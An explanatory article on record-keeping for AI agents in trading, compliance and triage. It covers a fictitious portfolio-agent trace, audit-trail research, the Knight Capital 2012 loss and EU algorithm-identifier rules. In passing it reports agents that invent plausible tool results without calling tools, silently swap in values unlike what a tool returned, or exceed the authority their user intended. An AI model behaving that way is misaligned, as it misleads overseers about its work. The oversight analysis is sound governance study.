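# Traceability requirements for AI agents in financial trading, compliance reporting and healthcare triage

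## What a record of an AI agent's work contains and what it can show

Traceability requirements are the laws, standards and contract terms that oblige the operator of an automated system to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct what the system did and who was responsible. Stock exchanges, banks and hospitals had to meet such requirements long before artificial intelligence. The requirements matter more now because firms have begun to give AI agents parts of trading, compliance reporting and medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care).

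An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases or order systems. A system that looks up a customer's bonds and sells some of them is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains what a bond is. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, emphasizes autonomy, describing agents that plan, decide and act without predefined rules. FINRA's member firms were already exploring agents that execute trades and agents that watch for market manipulation. In Britain, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that possible uses included adjusting a portfolio when markets swing.

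A tool call is a request that an agent sends to an outside system, such as a database query or a stock order. A trace is the time-ordered record of one agent run's instructions, inputs, model version, tool calls, outputs and approvals. An audit trail is the set of traces and related records that a firm keeps so that someone outside the operation can later reconstruct events. Provenance is the record of the data, documents, model and steps that an output came from. Verification tests an output against a source, a rule or a recomputation, without relying on a reader's judgement. In human review, a person reads the output before or after it takes effect and accepts, changes or rejects it.

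### A specimen trace

Suppose an investment firm runs an agent that keeps clients' portfolios near an agreed mix of shares and bonds. Client 4471 holds two exchange-traded funds, one of shares and one of bonds. The firm, the client and the run below are fictitious.

| No. | Time | Actor | Input | Model version | Tool call | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Scheduler | Standing instruction: restore client 4471's target mix if it is more than 5 points off | – | – | Run starts | Instruction signed by R. Shah, adviser |
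| 2 | 09:00:04 | Agent | Entry 1 | 3.2 | Look up mandate, client 4471 | 60% shares, 40% bonds | Not needed |
| 3 | 09:00:05 | Agent | Entry 1 | 3.2 | Look up holdings, client 4471 | 560 share-fund units, 300 bond-fund units | Not needed |
| 4 | 09:00:07 | Agent | Fund codes from entry 3 | 3.2 | Get prices | £12.50 and £10.00 | Not needed |
| 5 | 09:00:11 | Agent | Entries 2 to 4 | 3.2 | – | Mix is 70/30. Proposal: sell 80 share-fund units, buy 100 bond-fund units | Requested |
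| 6 | 09:14:40 | R. Shah | Entry 5 | – | – | Proposal accepted unchanged | Given |
| 7 | 09:14:42 | Agent | Entry 6 | 3.2 | Sell 80 share-fund units | Sold at £12.50, £1,000 received | Entry 6 |
| 8 | 09:14:45 | Agent | Entry 6 | 3.2 | Buy 100 bond-fund units | Bought at £10.00, £1,000 spent | Entry 6 |

The table doesn't show that the client had signed a new mandate two weeks earlier for 70% shares and 30% bonds. The letter was still in a clerk's tray. The portfolio was therefore exactly on target at nine o'clock, and the agent's trades moved it off target.

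If a trading agent's log is complete and unaltered, anyone can read from it which orders went out, when, on what data and after whose approval. A tamper-evident log makes any later change detectable.

It is harder to establish why the agent made that proposal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between the sequence of events, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being valid evidence for it. If entry 5 had included a paragraph of reasoning, that paragraph would count as the agent's own report, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a related gap, in which a model receives a corrupted result from a calculator and later uses a different value, often the correct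 one, without calling the calculator again or stating that the tool was wrong. The trace contains every call, but the answer does not follow from them. To find out what an answer depended on, someone has to change an input and run the agent again.

The trace also helps show who is answerable, because R. Shah's name appears in it twice. It does not show how to divide blame among the clerk with the letter, the managers who let an agent trade on a database that nobody had compared with the post, and Shah, who may or may not have opened the client's file in those fourteen minutes. Regulators look to the firm first. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms in November 2026 that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

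Even linking an agent to a person takes some engineering. If the agent trades under Shah's own login, the order system cannot distinguish between them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, and want each agent's actions to be traceable to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. They asked for public comment on how to achieve this, among other questions.

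The eight entries don't show whether the output was right. Recomputation confirms that 560 units at £12.50 make £7,000, that 300 units at £10.00 make £3,000, and that moving £1,000 turns 70/30 into 60/40. The trace also passes a rule check, because approval came before the first order. Only the signed letter, which is outside the trace, reveals the mistake. Tools that explain agents from their traces have the same limit. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a framework that sets out what an agent committed itself to and what evidence it had, but not whether its final answer is correct. An agent can also give a correct answer without having the evidence for it. In the simulation tasks of *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), some agents that had never seen the value answered correctly by guessing or by picking the nearest option. A compliance officer could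 not defend a figure obtained this way, even if it were correct.

A trace is still very useful for verification when the checker has the correct values to compare it with. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Because the tools were deterministic, a program could recompute what each should have returned, then check the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer. Three human annotators also judged 85 traces, and their verdicts differed from the program's on 18. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result instead. The annotators had only a description of each task, so the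 comparison shows what a reader misses without the source data and is a poor guide to how an expert with the data would do.

Gurram also replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier. Across 1,085 paired runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When a panel of language models judged the same answers against the task descriptions, it found a rise of 2.5 points. The error rates are weak evidence about current agents because most of the models were of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2 generation and the prompts did not specify the tools' parameters, but the same kind of error can still occur. If entry 3 had requested the holdings of client 4417, the agent would have received a believable portfolio and every sum would have added up. A busy adviser might well miss the error, but a rule that compares the identifiers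 in entries 1 and 3 would catch it.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The firm in the example had a good log, but many firms do not. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to state in *Auditable Agents* exactly what a log needs before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. Their own example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

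Accountability, auditability and auditing mean different things here. Accountability is the aim, and a firm reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the system's ability to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of using that evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. A company can pay for any amount of auditing and still not reach accountability if its system never produced the evidence.

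Auditability in turn requires five conditions. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the portfolio run.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the portfolio log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Entry 7 notes an order but omits the fund and the quantity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Shah rejected a first proposal, and the log holds only the second |
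| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log has no approval field |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The orders carry the agent's name and no link to Shah |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | An administrator can rewrite entry 6 without a trace |

The third row rests on a small formal result. Checking a log against a rule such as "every order needs prior approval" can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable. It is undecidable if any field the rule needs is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, however much else is logged. A firm that stores millions of orders without the approval field cannot tell whether any of them broke the rule. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it implies that a firm should write down its rules before designing the log, since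 nobody can later recover a field that left no mark anywhere.

They cite Aegis as evidence that such a log can be written at the moment of action without much delay. Aegis is a program that sits between an agent and its tools, applies a policy to each call before it executes, and writes a protected record of the call, its arguments, its output and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model response takes one to thirty seconds. Aegis recorded the immediate executor of an action better than the chain of people and agents behind it, so it only partly met the attribution condition. The evidence also comes from tools that the same group built, and nobody has yet shown all five conditions working together in an audit of one deployed system.

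A more basic restriction is that the framework's auditor checks whether the agent complied with policy, not whether the output was right. The portfolio run complied with every rule that a machine could check, but the client still ended up with the wrong portfolio. A rule that trades must match the client's current wishes, for example, would have covered this case, but it isn't machine-checkable, and the framework is limited to policies that are.

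### The history behind the model version

One column of the specimen trace gives only the model version, "3.2". An investigator will also want to know who approved that version, after what tests and with what settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a design for a record of that history and uses two invented scenarios to explain why it is needed.

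In the first scenario, a bank deploys BankGPT, an assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions while human loan officers keep authority over lending. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a product that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was serving that channel on that day, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, which users the rollout had reached, who had approved it, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to the scenario, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads in many current deployments.

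The second example concerns NoteAssist, which drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for primary care clinicians. A hospital system's safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal laboratory or imaging results, and in many of these cases the clinician had used NoteAssist. The missing records include the version and templates in use at each visit, the risk assessments behind the wider rollout, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. The record of how often they did so matters most for judging human review, because without it a hospital can prove that its policy required clinicians to check every draft but can't tell whether they did.

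The proposed design has three layers:

- Capture: small programs inside the training, deployment and monitoring software emit an event whenever something changes. People add events of their own for approvals, for waivers of normal controls and for formal statements such as a confirmation of licensing, each with an owner, a reason and a scope.
- Store: the events go into one append-only log. Every event carries a timestamp, the system and actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a details field, and codes that make tampering detectable.
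- Use: an auditor filters by identifier, rebuilds the timeline of one deployment, compares two versions, or exports a bounded set of events for a regulator.

Sectors can add requirements to the common core. For example, a high-risk profile might require an approval event before any deployment event. The team also wrote a small open-source library to show that a developer can add such logging to ordinary training code with a few lines.

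For BankGPT, the log would show the versions, settings and approvals. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received that advice, because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a chronology does not explain causes. Nian and colleagues also note that the design covers a model's life from training to monitoring but has no events for an agent's retries, fallbacks or hand-offs to other agents. An operator of agents therefore needs both the agent's trace and the model's history, joined by model version and deployment identifier, to show that version 3.2 sold the units and that a committee had approved that version.

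### What is at stake, and what the records cost

The harm caused by a gap in an agent's record depends on the field. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money or make investment decisions "at speed and scale". A trading agent acting on a faulty instruction can repeat a mistake many times before anyone reads the first entry. Compliance reporting is slower, but a firm vouches to the authorities that its report is true, so an unsupported sentence becomes the firm's own false statement. In triage, a patient who stays at home on an agent's advice may lose the hours in which treatment would have worked, whereas a trader can often reverse a bad order at a cost. Unless someone links the patient's later emergency to the earlier conversation, no one discovers the error.

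Privacy is one reason for operators not to keep everything. A triage trace must include the patient's symptoms to be useful, which makes it a medical record, and Nian and colleagues concede that full audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging metadata, redacted summaries and hashes (short codes computed from a text, which change if the text does), with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. A hash lets an auditor confirm that a given transcript is the original, but once the operator has deleted the transcript, nobody can check whether its advice was sound. Staff also have a privacy interest, because recording the fourteen minutes between entries 5 and 6 provides evidence about the quality of human review but also places R. Shah under surveillance.

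A firm that ran this eight-entry routine daily for 100,000 clients would write 200 million entries in a year of 250 trading days, and reviewers would need software to find the few that matter. More detailed tracing would multiply that number. Wang and colleagues call tracing single words or tokens the most detailed and resource-intensive level. They suggest matching the detail to the risk. For high-impact actions, the system would record each tool call's parameters as the agent runs, and for low-impact actions, less detailed tracing could be done afterwards.

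A firm also faces legal risk both in deleting traces and in keeping them. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm podcast with a guest from the record-keeping company Smarsh, discusses when AI outputs, chatbot exchanges and agent activity become records that a business must retain. A firm breaks a retention rule if it deletes a trace that turns out to be such a record, but keeping every draft, abandoned proposal and stray remark gives a regulator or an opposing lawyer more to ask for. In the portfolio case, the log is the client's best evidence that the firm traded on an outdated mandate, and also the firm's best evidence that the arithmetic was sound and that an adviser approved the trade.

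## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty orders in 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fault was in its order router, a conventional program that followed fixed instructions, not an AI agent. The case is relevant to AI agents because software with authority to trade malfunctioned faster than people could respond, and because investigators could later explain the failure in detail.

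The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

### How retired code came back into use

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system, split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, and sent those to exchanges and other venues. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends orders for 100 at a time, some part of the system has to count the shares bought and stop the router at 1,000.

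An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anyone switched it back on.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" now started the new function on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

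Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. The SEC found that another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight therefore had the data it needed to stop the trading while it was happening.

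### What a person could have done in the time

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and 89,000 trades a minute. A reviewer reading one trade a second for the whole 45 minutes would have seen 2,700 of them, fewer than one in a thousand.

Knight's senior staff could see that something was wrong without reading every trade. At the open, they noticed a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. If those positions grew evenly and all passed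 through the account, it exceeded its limit within the first second.

Exceeding the limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to order entry. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades and sent no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Under that morning's volume, PMON ran late and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

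Knight had no procedures for an incident of this kind and left its technology team to look for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The loss averaged just over $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, although Knight realised it only as it closed out the positions. At that rate, Knight would still have lost about $100 million if a team had found the fault and disconnected the router within ten minutes.

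In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed Knight close to bankruptcy. KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* reported that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. A rival, Getco, helped to rescue the firm and later merged with it.

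### The emails before the market opened

Knight had received warnings from about 8:01 that morning, when the router began to process some other orders, meant for pre-market trading. An internal system generated emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", and by 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

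The emails were good records because they were prompt and named both the router and the retired function. But a hurried reader might have found the word "disabled" reassuring, and people give routine messages limited attention anyway. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the losses.

### The rule that Knight had broken

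Less than two years earlier, the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to prevent this kind of accident. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, for themselves or for customers, and requires them to have controls that reject bad orders before they reach the market.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, explains why with a calculation. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and two minutes pass before anyone detects the problem, it will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For the same reason, the SEC wanted brokers to measure their exposure by the orders they had entered, without waiting to see which ones the market executed.

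Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the SEC described these reports as a "valuable supplement" to pre-trade controls. Pre-trade controls can block an order before the firm takes on the exposure, even if nobody is monitoring, whereas staff receive the reports only after the trade.

Knight fell short on nearly every part of the rule.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
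|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm past a pre-set capital limit | Position limits for some trading groups, which ignored orders still outstanding, and no firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| Reject orders that are erroneous in price or size, or that look like duplicates | Checks at earlier stages, but none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
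| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete document that omitted one market-making desk until July 2012 |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify that the controls comply | A certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply |

Knight had one price control close to the router. It stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best quote, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

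The firm had also had a more general warning about its controls. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, generated quotes from it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, although exchanges had already brought their own cases.

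An on-screen warning does not satisfy the rule if staff can dismiss it. Mondaq's *Broker Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failure to Implement Risk Management Controls* describes a broker that guarded against erroneous orders with a warning on orders of more than 10,000 shares. Staff could override the warning without management review, and FINRA counted this among the firm's failings. ESMA, the European markets regulator, set out its own expectations for pre-trade controls in 2026.

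### What the records allowed investigators to reconstruct

The SEC's account goes back to the retirement of Power Peg in 2003 and gives the minute of the first email. It identifies the change to the counting step, the server that the technician missed and the value of Knight's accumulated positions, and it distinguishes the 212 customer orders from the ones that triggered the emails. Findings this specific must have drawn on several kinds of record, presumably the code history, the state of each server, the emails and the trade data. A trade log alone would have recorded the 4 million purchases and sales but not their cause.

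Many of the unintended orders were short sales that Knight had wrongly marked "long", meaning sales of shares it owned. This broke a separate SEC rule. An investigator who relied on the labels would have misread those orders, even with a complete log.

Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete, so staff spent considerable time filling the gaps before they could evaluate anything. The SEC found that this harmed the reviews. Good documentation can therefore help prevent an accident if someone uses it to look for missing controls in advance.

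The published findings are detailed enough for outsiders to build a working model of what happened that morning. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss* includes a simulator that labels each number as an SEC finding or an assumption and produces the same totals for the same starting value. Because the simulator models Knight's router and does not run the original code, it can illustrate the explanation but cannot confirm it.

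According to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*, the SEC is considering scrapping the present form of the consolidated audit trail, the market-wide record US regulators use to monitor trading across exchanges, and overseeing that trading directly.

None of Knight's records reduced the loss once the market had opened. Before then, people had several easy chances to prevent it. A second technician could have checked the eight servers, a programmer could have retested Power Peg in 2005, and someone could have read the emails. After 9:30, a person could still have disconnected the router, but only after minutes of heavy losses. To keep the loss small, Knight needed an automatic check at the router's exit, such as one that blocked further child orders once a customer's order was filled. The SEC did not estimate how much such a check would have saved, and a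 firm-wide capital limit would have saved little if Knight had set it too high.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The market access rule applies to brokers with access to the market, whatever software they use. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules also continue to apply when a firm uses generative AI. A broker whose AI agent sends orders to an exchange therefore needs the same automatic blocks as Knight did.

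The place of the check matters as much for an agent as it did for the router. Knight's earlier controls examined customers' orders on their way in, but those orders were fine and the fault arose afterwards. Similarly, a firm that approves an agent's instructions or plan has not yet checked the order the agent sends. The check belongs between the agent and the order system, as in Nian and colleagues' Aegis.

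A firm updating an agent's model or instructions may miss one machine, much as Knight missed one server, and the two versions may then treat the same order differently. FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking which model version they used and when, and storing logs of prompts and outputs, but it does not require either.

The comparison is weaker for testing. Power Peg had a consistent defect that a retest in 2005 could have exposed. An agent may respond differently to the same request on another day, so a successful test is weaker evidence about its next run. FINRA warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make its results hard to trace. Investigators could read Knight's code to find out why the router kept trading, but they would have nothing as easy to read for an agent.

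An agent's mistake may also differ completely from Knight's. The sale of £1,000 of fund units for client 4471 was wrong for the client, but it would pass any sensible limit on size, price or duplication. Even a large error can consist of one action. *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article from the comparison site Finder republished by the US radio station K99.1FM, describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. This is thin evidence, but it shows why a firm needs several kinds of limit. A cap on payment size would have stopped that transfer, but a cap on the number of orders would not.

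Agents are also much slower than Knight's router. A model usually needs at least a second for each response, so a single agent that considered each order separately could not come near 1,500 trades a second. But it could start a conventional program that trades that fast. Professional desks may not face this problem soon. The traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

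Many agents acting at once would pose a problem that Knight did not. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed how agents could transform markets. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports her warning that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis. Each firm might then stay within its own capital limit while all of them sold together. The Bank is therefore exploring market-wide "kill switches" that could halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened financial stability.

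## How European order records name the algorithm behind a trade

A log of Knight's trades would have listed millions of purchases and sales without naming the function that caused them. European law now requires order records to identify the algorithm. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and its companion regulation, MiFIR, took effect in January 2018. Their technical standards require one code for the person or algorithm that decided on a trade and another for the person or algorithm that executed it. A code for an algorithm is called an algorithm identifier. The standards predate trading with language models but make no exception for it.

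### Where the two codes appear

The two codes can appear in the order record that the trading venue (an exchange or similar market) keeps, in the firm's own order record, and in the transaction report that the firm sends its regulator by the end of the next working day.

| Record | Regulation | Who produces it | Decision code | Execution code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue's order record | 2017/580 | Trading venue | Field 4 | Field 5 |
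| Firm's order record | 2017/589 | Firm that uses high-frequency techniques | Field 6 of the decision record | Field 4 of the outgoing-order record |
| Transaction report | 2017/590 | Investment firm | Field 57 | Field 59 |

The investment decision is the choice to buy or sell a particular instrument. According to the copy of Regulation 2017/590 in the legal database Better Regulation, execution means choosing the venue, the firm to receive the order, or the order's conditions. The code for a person is a national identifier, such as a National Insurance number. For an algorithm, the firm makes up a code of at most 50 characters.

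Venues must record both codes for every order, under an article of Regulation 2017/580 called *Identification of the relevant parties*. They also log the order's entry and any change, cancellation, rejection or execution, each with a timestamp and a sequence number. A transaction report covers only completed trades, so it omits an order that an agent placed and then cancelled. To see that order, the regulator has to ask the venue or the firm. Better Regulation's *Mechanism to exchange order data* reproduces a newer EU rule that gave national authorities until 5 June 2026 to set up a system for exchanging order data, covering venues with significant cross-border business.

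The format in Regulation 2017/589 applies only to high-frequency traders, whose systems send orders at very high rates. Other firms keep a similar record under Regulation 2017/565. An agent that takes a second or more to respond would usually come under 2017/565.

Most of these standards are unchanged in late 2026. ESMA considered amending the rules on venue records and transaction reports but proposed no changes (*Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24*, 2025). Britain kept its own copies of the standards when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook has the same two fields.

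The EU replaced its standard on clocks, Regulation 2017/574, with Regulation 2025/1155 on 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time and record times to a tenth of a microsecond or better. They can send several thousand orders a second, and without precise clocks nobody could tell which came first. For trading by voice, one second is enough. Firms must also document the exact point in their systems where they apply timestamps. The Commission's text of the regulation, in the register of the Council of the EU, has no row for algorithms that trade more slowly than high-frequency ones, as most agents would.

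### One sale recorded three ways

Suppose that the firm that manages client 4471's portfolio is a member of an exchange. It has a discretionary mandate, so it can trade without asking the client each time. It could sell the 80 share-fund units in any of these ways:

- R. Shah decides on the sale and enters the order by hand.
- A fixed program sells whenever shares are more than five points above target, and a separate execution program picks the venue and the moment.
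- The language-model agent proposes the sale, Shah accepts the proposal unchanged, and the agent places the order.

The venue's record would then contain the following entries. All the codes are invented.

| Field | Shah alone | Fixed program | Agent with Shah's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Client | Client's national identifier | Client's national identifier | Client's national identifier |
| 4. Investment decision | GBQQ123456C | REBAL01 | AGENT07 or GBQQ123456C |
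| 5. Execution | GBQQ123456C | EXEC04 | AGENT07 |
| 32. Buy or sell | SELL | SELL | SELL |
| 36. Initial quantity | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The agent's sale has two possible decision codes because the agent chose the fund and the quantity, but Shah could have refused. Under the FCA's text on execution, if "a combination of persons and algorithms" takes part, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible. The equivalent rule for the decision, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, covers several people deciding together but not a person and an algorithm deciding together.

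Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. ESMA states in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a trader's approval does not take an order outside this definition, because the algorithm has still determined the parameters. It also lists portfolio rebalancing as an example of algorithmic trading. Trading is not algorithmic if the program only points out an opportunity. If the agent had only told Shah that the client held too many shares, and Shah had then chosen the fund, the quantity and the time, the sale would have been ordinary trading.

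On this reasoning, AGENT07 is the better entry, although the briefing does not discuss the decision field. A regulator searching for the agent's investment decisions would miss this one if field 4 held Shah's number. But if AGENT07 is entered in both fields, the record doesn't show that a person approved the sale, which the regulator would need to know to judge the firm's human review. The agent's own trace can record both the agent's decision and the person's approval.

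If the firm were not a member of the exchange and sent the order through a broker, the exchange's decision field would be blank, because that field covers only people and algorithms inside the member firm. The exchange would then have no record that an agent had made the decision.

### When a changed agent needs a new identifier

The rule on investment decisions sets three conditions for an algorithm identifier. It must be unique for each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades. Once a firm assigns the identifier to an algorithm or version, it must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. The identifier must also be unique over time, so a firm cannot give a retired algorithm's identifier to a new one, which is a sensible restriction given Knight's reuse of an old flag.

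The identifier's main benefit is grouping one algorithm's orders across markets and days, so a regulator that sees a suspicious pattern can ask the firm about the right program. The firm can decide whether a conventional program is a new "set of code" by comparing files. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt (the written instructions it receives), its model, its tools and the surrounding code, and any of these can change while the rest stay the same.

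ESMA's briefing lists changes after which a firm should consider retesting an algorithm, but it does not link changes to identifiers. The table below applies that list to the portfolio agent. The last column is an interpretation of the identifier rule.

| Change to the agent | ESMA's type of change | New identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells it to buy falling shares instead of restoring a target mix | Decision rules | Yes, because the strategy is new |
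| Someone rewords the prompt without meaning to change the strategy | Decision rules, if behaviour may change | Unclear |
| Model 3.3 replaces 3.2 | Adaptive capabilities | Unclear, because the strategy and the surrounding code are the same |
| It gains a tool for searching the news | External dependencies, if the tool counts as a new data feed | Unclear |
| It begins to trade bond futures | Scope | No, because the identifier applies regardless of instrument |

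The bond futures example shows that a firm may need to retest an agent without renaming it. Whether the model update requires a new name is harder to decide. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt, so from a regulator's point of view the algorithm has changed, but a firm could argue that its code and strategy are the same.

A firm could put every version into the identifier. A code such as AGENT07M33P12T4 could stand for model 3.3, prompt 12 and toolset 4, using only 15 of the 50 characters. But if the firm wrote a separate prompt for each of 100,000 clients, it would have 100,000 identifiers, and a regulator could no longer easily see that one agent was behind all the orders. ESMA describes the same problem with strategies, saying that some firms may lump many together as one while others may claim to have thousands.

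The firm could instead keep one identifier and rely on its change log. ESMA states that firms must timestamp, approve and record all material changes, meaning any that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Under the *General organisational requirements* of Regulation 2017/589, a person designated by senior management must authorise each substantial update. A regulator could then match the time of an order to the version in use and the person who authorised that version.

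This method works only if one version runs at a time. When Knight's faulty trading began, seven servers ran the new code and one ran the old. With a single identifier for the router, orders from all eight would have carried the same identifier, and anyone checking the change log would have concluded that they all came from the new version. The method also fails if a supplier updates a model without telling the firm, because the log would have no entry for the change. Adding a version number to the identifier would solve the first problem but not the second.

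### What the order record omits

None of the records has a field for why the decision-maker wanted to trade. For each decision to deal, the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* lists 28 fields, most of which describe the client, the instrument, the price and the quantity. The last is a free-text field for instructions and conditions that the client sent with the order. No field is provided for the agent's prompt, the documents it read, its tool calls or the options it rejected.

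For client 4471, the record would show that AGENT07 sold 80 units and when, but not that the agent had looked up a 60/40 mandate. An investigator therefore could not see which figure to compare with the client's new letter. A proposal that Shah rejected would leave no record at the exchange, since no order would have reached it. A firm that wants to investigate its own agent therefore also has to keep traces, each with the order's identification code to match it to the exchange's record.

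The firm must record the exact time of the decision to deal, but even a timestamp accurate to a tenth of a microsecond does not establish who made that decision. The agent made its proposal at 09:00:11 and Shah accepted it at 09:14:40, so the time of the decision differs by more than 14 minutes depending on which of them made it.

### ESMA's advice on AI and trading controls

ESMA published its briefing on 26 February 2026, after a review of how firms in the EU prevent erroneous orders. The review, which followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it, but many of the duties it describes are binding under MiFID II and Regulation 2017/589. In *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the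 law firm Macfarlanes treats the rest as a statement of what supervisors expect and suggests that British firms may find it useful too.

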